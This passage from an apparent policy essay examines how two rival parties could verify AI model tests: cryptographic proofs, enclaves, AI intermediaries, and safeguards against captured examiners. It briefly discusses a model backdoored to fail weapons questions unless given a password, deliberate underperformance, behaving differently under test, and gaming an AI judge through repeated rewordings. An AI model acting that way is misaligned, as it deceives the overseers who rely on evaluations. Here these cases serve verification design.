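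*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a sampling method that hides the weights and works on the model as it normally runs, with an allowance for rounding. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. A customer who fears a wholesale switch to a cheaper model may accept this. In a weapons test, a few wrong words can ruin an answer, so B should insist on a proof of every token.

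### A test with 1,000 questions

Suppose B sends 1,000 questions after A has committed to its weights, and each question and its answer fit into 4,096 tokens. By Solberg's figures for the 32-billion-parameter model, the proofs would take about 26 hours on one graphics chip and cost $64. They would fill 141 gigabytes, and B would need a little over five hours to check them on one processor core. If time and cost grow in proportion to the number of weights, the proofs for a trillion-parameter model would cost $2,000 and take 33 days on one chip, or less than a day on 40 chips.

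Money is therefore no obstacle. But 19 such tests would produce 19,000 proofs, enough to reveal the weights, so A would have to wait for a zero-knowledge version. That version would cost more, though probably not enough to matter to a state.

The whole-number model also differs slightly from the original. It chose the same next token at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text, although whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models lost at most 1.6 percentage points on a broad knowledge test. Song objects that such proofs describe a stand-in for the model that customers use. A and B could answer this objection by agreeing that A will release the whole-number version. In Solberg's tests, it generated text 79% as fast as a conventional compressed version when serving 32 users at once, which A might accept.

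A still sees the questions, so B can use each one only once.

### Proving how A trained the model

A proof of training would follow the same steps. A would commit to the data, the starting weights and the training recipe, then prove that every update followed from them. In 2024, a system called Kaizen took 15 minutes to prove one update of an image model with 10 million parameters. Leading language models are far larger and need many updates. If proving made training roughly 50 times as expensive, as it does for answers in Sable, a $100 million run would cost about $5 billion with proofs.

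Researchers have therefore tried to prove narrower claims. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves a claim about the outcome of training rather than its individual steps, using a challenge text of 512 tokens. For models with 1–2 billion parameters, generating a proof took 41–59 seconds. The proofs were 17–20 MiB, and a verifier could check them in under half a second. For a 13-billion-parameter model, generating a proof took 131 seconds. Committing to the weights took about two more minutes per billion parameters, but A has to do this only once.

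This kind of proof would not show B what else was in the training data. A full proof of a short training run might be more useful. If B suspects a hidden ability, A could prove that it trained the committed model on B's 50 examples and that the resulting model still scored below the threshold. Fifty examples are a tiny part of a normal training run, so the computation needed for the proof might be manageable.

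### Keeping B's questions secret too

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A textbook version of RSA, a common encryption method, allows this for multiplication. With a toy key, 2 is encrypted as 8 and 4 as 31. A computer given only the encrypted numbers multiplies 8 by 31 to get 248, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 33. Decrypting 17 gives 8, the product of 2 and 4. Newer schemes also allow addition, and the two operations together are enough to approximate a whole language model.

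B could then send encrypted questions, and A could return encrypted answers that only B can read. This is slow. In 2025, a system called THOR took ten minutes on one graphics chip to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a 2018 model with about 110 million parameters. Encryption alone doesn't show which model A used, so B would also need a proof. And B would receive every answer in full, though A may want to reveal only a pass or a fail.

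In joint computation, the parties split their secrets among several computers. Suppose A has the number 20, B has 30, and they want to learn only the sum. A splits 20 into 7 and 13, and B splits 30 into 21 and 9. One computer gets 7 and 21 and outputs 28. The other gets 13 and 9 and outputs 22. The total is 50, and if the pieces are random enough, neither computer can determine A's or B's number. Multiplication requires the computers to exchange messages, and a language model needs billions of multiplications for every token.

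*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites a system called PUMA that took five minutes to produce one token when running a 7-billion-parameter model this way. At that speed, 1,000 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would take three and a half days, and 1,000 answers of 2,000 tokens would take 19 years. PUMA's security also depends on its three computers following the protocol and not pooling the data they receive. A and B could use protocols that protect better against cheating, but those are even slower.

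These methods can still take less computation than proofs, because hiding the input already provides part of the verification. Pal and colleagues argue that a provider who can't read a request can be checked with little extra computation. This approach would suit a small model better than A's newest one.

### What the equations leave out

Suppose A has trained its model to fail questions about nerve agents unless they contain a password. A can honestly prove that the committed weights produced each wrong answer. Song likewise excludes a model that strategically cuts its own reasoning short. An examiner could try to bring out the hidden ability by fine-tuning a copy of the model. That test isn't conclusive either, but B would learn much more from it than from a proof that the model failed.

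A proof also does not make the test good, a problem Baker and colleagues treat separately. People who know the weapons still have to judge the test's questions.

A chooses which weights to commit to, so a proof, like an examination of the declared model, can't rule out a second model.

Proofs are better suited to checking whether the public is served the tested weights. B's agents could buy ordinary accounts and demand proofs for some of the replies they receive. A would have to commit to the details of every reply when sending it, before knowing which ones B would choose. If B chose one reply in 1,000 and proving a reply cost 50 times as much as generating it, A would spend only 5% more on computing.

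### An AI model that sees both secrets

An intermediary must understand ordinary language to judge a test or read training records, and A and B may not trust any human with the job. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving it to an AI model. The parties agree on the model, its instructions, what each may input and what the model may output. The model reads both sides' secrets, gives an answer such as yes or no, and keeps nothing.

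In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data safely. An AI model gets access to the company's code and database but may answer only YES or NO. In the running example, a model could mark A's answers using B's notes on what counts as dangerous help, or search A's training records for material resembling B's questions. Writing a program to make those judgments would be very hard.

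The proposal has three conditions. The model must remember nothing between uses, the parties must be able to verify which model is running and control everything that enters or leaves, and the model must be honest and good enough at the task. Shumailov and colleagues imagine a chip with the model built in, which inspectors could X-ray and compare with its blueprints. It would sit in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and its memory would lose everything when the power went off. For now they suggest using enclaves, which, unlike a proof, require trusting the chip maker.

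Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of their approach. Cryptographers can prove what their methods guarantee, but there may be no exact definition of a correct answer to a question in ordinary language. In a test with random graphs, they asked Gemini 1.5 Flash whether each graph was coloured so that no two neighbouring points had the same colour. It was right 35% of the time and recognised only 14% of the correct colourings. Models have improved enormously since January 2025, so these figures are out of date. Their remedy, letting the model write a small program to do the checking, still makes sense for any question that a program can answer.

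Deliberate manipulation is harder to fix. If the model is public, A can try different wordings on its own copy until one makes the model output yes. Keeping the model secret would make that harder, but then A and B couldn't inspect it for a hidden bias in favour of whoever trained it.

A and B could each bring a model, accept a verdict only if the two models agree, and send disagreements to human assessors. That would protect against a biased model, but not against text that causes both models to err. An AI intermediary therefore seems better suited to deciding what humans should review than to approving a weapons-related model on its own.

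### Proof before trust

Dong thinks the United States and China should start cooperating before they rebuild trust. Cold War arms control relied on seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections rather than trust. To Beijing, tests built around American companies' closed models look inseparable from those companies' interests, while Washington finds little reassurance in a safety pledge without outside verification. Dong wants scientists from both countries to build the verification tools together, including records of which model ran and what it did.

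This is a strong argument for proofs in particular, because B can check one without allying with A or buying A's chips. Dong also concedes that the choice of red lines and test data will remain political, and that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Verification would have to be continuous and independent, which would still require a lot of work from examiners.

Others stress that the tools are unfinished. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes current proof systems as early-stage infrastructure. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a non-expert's overview by David (in Somerville) (2026), says that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to restart. Harack and colleagues expect verification of computing rules to focus on hardware, since chips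 are easier to control than data or algorithms.

The machine in A and B's neutral data centre could run the test and also produce a zero-knowledge proof of the verdict, using commitments to hide the weights and the questions. A compromised chip could then no longer fake a pass, but A and B would still need the guarded room to protect their secrets.

| Claim | Zero-knowledge proof | Enclave | Human examiner |
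|---|---|---|---|
| These weights gave these answers | Best choice, if A may see the questions | Works if the hardware holds | Can watch the test but not the calculation |
| The model scores below the line on questions A must not see | Works only if a machine outside A's control makes the proof | Best choice, in a jointly guarded room | Needs both sides' trust with both secrets |
| The public gets the tested weights | Works for replies that come with a proof | Works for machines that send attestations | Can compare samples of replies |
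| A trained the model only as declared | Too expensive for a large run | Might work if the whole run took place in enclaves | Can read records and question staff |
| The test measures a real danger | No | No | Best choice |
| The model did not fail on purpose | No | Can keep further experiments secret | Best choice, but some doubt remains |
| A has no second model | No | No | May find signs through inspections and interviews |

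## How intermediaries are compromised or captured

A and B need a human examiner to check some claims, and even a sealed room needs people to approve the programs and guard the doors. Any of these people may secretly work for one side or come to depend on it. Other kinds of intermediary have failed in both ways.

### A company with a secret owner

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments. According to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020), the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, signed a secret agreement about the company in 1970. They owned and ran it together, and a law firm in Liechtenstein helped them hide this. The Daily Herald reports that the CIA and the National Security Agency controlled nearly everything Crypto AG did, including hiring and sales, and sabotaged its encryption.

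More than 120 countries used the machines, according to Le News' *The Swiss company that spied on the world* (2020). The evidence is unusually strong because it comes from a CIA history completed in 2004 and an oral history that German intelligence officials compiled in 2008.

Crypto AG's machines scrambled messages weakly, but only an expert would have noticed. The company dismissed an engineer, Peter Frutiger, in 1977 after he fixed weaknesses in Syria's machines. Iran became suspicious and arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, in 1992. It held him for nine months, although he didn't know that the CIA and the BND owned the company. The BND then sold its share, but the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

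Switzerland's neutrality did not protect Crypto AG's customers. Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair* reports that a Swiss parliamentary investigation found the country's intelligence service had known about the CIA's role since 1993 and later benefited from it. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) adds that the service did not inform the responsible minister. A minister in a neutral state could therefore sincerely but wrongly assure A and B that an examiner was independent.

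A and B should ask who owns, funds and appoints the examiner, but Crypto AG's paperwork would probably have passed such a check. They are safer if they don't depend on equipment or software that only the examiner understands. The Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto AG's machines, so the company's secret owners could not use them to read either country's messages. A and B can get similar protection if each of them reads the testing program and builds it themselves, though this doesn't help if a chip maker has shared its signing keys.

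### Inspection as a cover for spying

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) began work in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The security units that hid evidence from the inspectors also protected Saddam Hussein, so listening to these units' radios was useful both to the inspectors and to anyone planning to overthrow Saddam.

Time reported that Scott Ritter, an American inspector, persuaded Israel's intelligence service to supply radio scanners, which inspectors at first carried around Iraq in backpacks. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that the United States had monitored the security units' coded radio messages on and off for nearly three years, using equipment that UN inspectors had secretly installed. American officials described the intelligence they received as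 a byproduct of the inspectors' mission (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*).

That defence is weaker for a second operation. In 1996 American technicians installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office. They also hid antennas in it to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The newspaper said UNSCOM neither knew about this nor benefited from it. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, the White House acknowledged gathering intelligence but would not comment on whether it had hidden this from UNSCOM. Public knowledge of this operation rests mainly on unnamed officials and documents, whereas the first operation is well established.

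Arms Control Today wrote that the reports might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq let none back in until November 2002. The commission that replaced UNSCOM employed its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from governments. This made their loyalties clearer, though a UN employee can still work for a state.

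A could protect itself from hidden antennas by random selection, which also exposes rigged detectors in warhead inspections. If B brings five copies of every device, one of them altered, and A picks four at random to take apart, A has an 80% chance of opening the altered one.

Iran has accused the IAEA of similar abuses for years. In 2010 it barred two inspectors, saying they had written a false report and leaked information. The agency replied that it had full confidence in their professionalism and impartiality. Iranian officials have also said the agency helped the killers of Iranian nuclear scientists identify their targets. In June 2025 Iranian media published documents, supposedly captured from Israel, as evidence that the agency had given scientists' names to Israel. The agency denies working for any state.

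Confidential IAEA reports regularly reach journalists within hours of going to member states. But nobody has publicly shown that agency staff gave the names of Iranian nuclear scientists to the people who killed them, and the killers may not have needed their help. A 2007 UN sanctions list named Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, who were both later attacked, and Israel stole much of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018. In June 2025, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that Iran had itself obtained confidential agency documents.

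Iran can't prove its accusation, and the agency can't prove that no inspector ever passed on a name. A and B would have the same problem after any leak. Their access log can greatly shorten the list of suspects, but it won't record what someone said in conversation.

### Theft from the examiner

An examiner can also lose secrets without being disloyal. In April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, in The Hague. Their rented car was parked at a hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters, with an antenna and other equipment in the boot for breaking into the organisation's wireless network. The OPCW was then analysing the nerve agent from the attack on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. The Dutch expelled the four men and made the case public in October. Russia said the men had been on a routine trip.

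They also had train tickets to Switzerland, where a laboratory in Spiez does analysis for the OPCW. An attacker who can't get into the main office may try a contractor, so A and B need to protect every place that handles their secrets. A and B should also choose a host state with good counterintelligence, since the Dutch service, with British help, stopped this attempt.

An examiner can reduce the damage by limiting what each employee knows. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

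### Payment by the party under examination

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and its competitor Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. In a 2012 study, John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie used the gap between these dates to measure how ratings were affected by who paid for them. They compared both agencies' ratings of the same bonds, so differences between bonds could not explain the results.

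When Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings and Standard & Poor's did not, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings on average than Moody's. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was mostly among bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where the agency had the most to gain from pleasing the issuer.

The financial crisis made obvious the risk of having issuers pay the agencies that rate their securities. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the US commission that investigated the crisis. The payments were only part of the reason. The agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall.

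AI evaluators have different funding policies. METR takes no money from AI companies and relies on donations, which it refuses even from employees of the leading companies. It also gets money from the UK AI Security Institute and has a contract with the European AI Office, so China might not see it as neutral. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly. FAR.AI promises in *We are committed to transparency* to disclose what share of its revenue comes from consulting for commercial developers, and says it has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish.

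Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent, because it still needs companies to grant it access. In its study of four companies' internal models in early 2026, METR let any company withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It attributes these choices partly to its need for good relations with the companies, but stands by its conclusions.

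Contracts can also limit what evaluators disclose. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers to pay all its outside evaluators and never makes payment depend on the results. The evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. In the contract excerpts it released, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract. When an evaluator under such terms says nothing about a model, readers can't tell whether it found nothing or was not allowed to report what it found.

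### The dismissals at OpenAI

Examiners also rely on employees who are willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak says OpenAI explained verbally that the reason was the way Korbak had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

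OpenAI says it dismissed all three because a thorough investigation found that they had violated clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face case. It has not disclosed the specific violations.

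Researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni give their side in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They say Korbak tried to follow OpenAI's policies while the company was still writing the rules for an unprecedented investigation. According to the letter, Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting, asked IT to end this access when it was no longer needed, and later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. They also say Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them outside the company. All three deny leaking information about a new model design to the press.

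Outsiders can't determine the real reason for these dismissals without the evidence. OpenAI must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and A would insist on the same right. But employees who don't know which conversation could get them fired will probably tell examiners less, whatever the reason was. A and B could agree in advance on a written list of what A's staff may tell examiners. If A wants to dismiss an employee who works with the examiners, a person both sides accept could review the evidence first, while A suspends that employee's access to secrets.

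The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but in November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to place assessors inside the company. Safety researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme falls far short of the employee-like access OpenAI had promised.

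The new terms let assessors say more about the limits on their work than the 2025 contracts did, which is an important improvement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI refused. But OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo Research's terms, under which OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

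People also move between evaluators and the companies they evaluate. Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research. Elizabeth Barnes, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, writes that METR has to compete for staff with AI companies, whose pay is rising steeply. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An examiner who hopes for a job or a sale has a reason to soften findings, though none of this shows that anyone did. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols.

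### Safeguards and their gaps

| Safeguard | How it would work for A and B | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | Both pay in advance into a fund that neither controls | Dependence on access, free computing or future jobs |
| Random assignment | A draw decides who examines each model | A bias that everyone on the list shares |
| Two independent examiners | Each submits a verdict before seeing the other's | A common owner or funder; more people also see the secrets |
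| Rotation | Examiners move on after a fixed term | Someone who was working for one side from the start |
| Limits on later employment | Examiners wait two years before joining a company they examined | Jobs promised for after the wait, or given to relatives |
| Published methods | Outsiders look for mistakes in the procedure | Staff who depart from the procedure in secret |
| Appeal | A second panel re-examines a disputed verdict | A false pass that nobody disputes |

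The evidence is strongest for changing who chooses and pays the auditor, as the Gujarat experiment did. A second examiner can also help, especially if a different party pays for it. Han Xia found in a 2014 study that Standard & Poor's ratings of a company became more accurate after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began rating the same company.

Limits on later employment have a less certain effect. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found in 2016 that credit analysts rated their future employers more favourably before changing jobs. But Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers who left the US Securities and Exchange Commission for law firms defending companies had, on average, enforced the law more aggressively while in office, and being a tough opponent may help a lawyer get a better job. A ban should therefore mainly cover jobs with the parties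 an examiner has judged, because with a broader ban A and B may lose good recruits for little benefit.

Appeals help only if the party that might be harmed can start one. A will appeal a wrong fail, but B may never learn of a wrong pass, so B still needs random retests. A and B would also need audits of the examiner's independence, like those at Huawei's British centre, but even a perfect audit of the accounts doesn't show whether the examiner reports everything it finds.

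### Planting known violations

Suppose the examiner reads the 400 answers from A's model and marks those that give dangerous help. The model gives dangerous help in 78 of them, or 19.5%, which falls in the unclear band that A and B agreed on. If the examiner secretly ignores 20% of the dangerous answers, it reports about 62, or 15.5%, and the model passes.

To catch this, each side writes ten answers that are certainly dangerous and gives the other a hash of them in advance. A machine that both sides have inspected mixes these twenty answers with the model's and removes all labels. Once the examiner has submitted its marks, each side reveals its ten, and the machine leaves them out of the model's score.

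If the examiner ignores each dangerous answer with a 20% chance, the chance that it marks all ten of B's planted answers correctly is about 11% (0.8¹⁰). B therefore has an 89% chance of seeing at least one omission. A has the same chance with its own ten, and the chance with all 20 is almost 99%. If the examiner ignores only 5% of dangerous answers, ten planted answers reveal an omission 40% of the time, and B would need 59 for a 95% chance.

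An honest examiner who accidentally overlooks 2% of dangerous answers has an 18% chance of missing at least one of the ten, so a single miss shouldn't count as proof of capture. If A and B opened an inquiry only after two misses, they would wrongly suspect the honest examiner less than 2% of the time and catch the dishonest one 62% of the time, or 86% over two rounds.

All these figures hold only if the examiner can't recognise the planted answers. If it recognises half of them, it can mark those honestly, and B's chance of seeing an omission drops from 89% to 67%. If it recognises them all, the test can't reveal any omissions. B's answers therefore have to match the length and style of the model's, and B may find it easiest to get them from a similar public model that it has trained to be dangerous.

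B also can't rely on the ten answers that A writes, because A could tell a friendly examiner what they are. For its own protection, A should also plant some harmless answers to catch an examiner who invents violations.

### Noticing capture before leaving the agreement

No single sign proves capture, but A and B should watch for several:

- The examiner misses planted violations more often than its known error rate would explain.
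- A second examiner repeatedly reaches different verdicts on the same models.
- The examiner can't or won't explain who owns it or where its money comes from.
- Examiners who report failures leave, lose their access or stop getting assignments.
- Equipment has parts that its approved plans don't show, or staff collect data that the test doesn't need.
- A's model does much better on questions the examiner has already seen than on new ones.

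The last sign might also reveal a theft. Suppose A's model gives dangerous answers to 15% of 200 used questions and 30% of 200 fresh questions drawn at random from the same pool. A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, so it would suggest that A had learned the used questions. However, A might have got them from B's staff rather than from the examiner.

If B suspects capture, it should first secure the logs, the hashes, the planted answers and the deposited copy of the model as evidence. It should then ask for a second examination by people with a different employer and funder. Meanwhile, the suspected examiner should lose access to new secrets, and A should hold back any release that depends on that examiner's work. Each step needs a deadline.

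If the second examination confirms the problem, the parties can replace the examiner and repeat its recent tests, starting with models already in wide use. A may have known nothing about it, since a third state or a greedy employee could be responsible. The agreement should therefore treat capture as a fault in the examiner until the dispute panel finds that one of the parties caused it.

B may still want to leave if A caused the problem or refuses a new examination. B should first give its evidence to the panel and work out what it could still observe after leaving. When UNSCOM's inspections ended, Iraq got rid of inspectors it considered spies, but foreign governments lost their best source of information about its weapons for almost four years. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons it no longer had.
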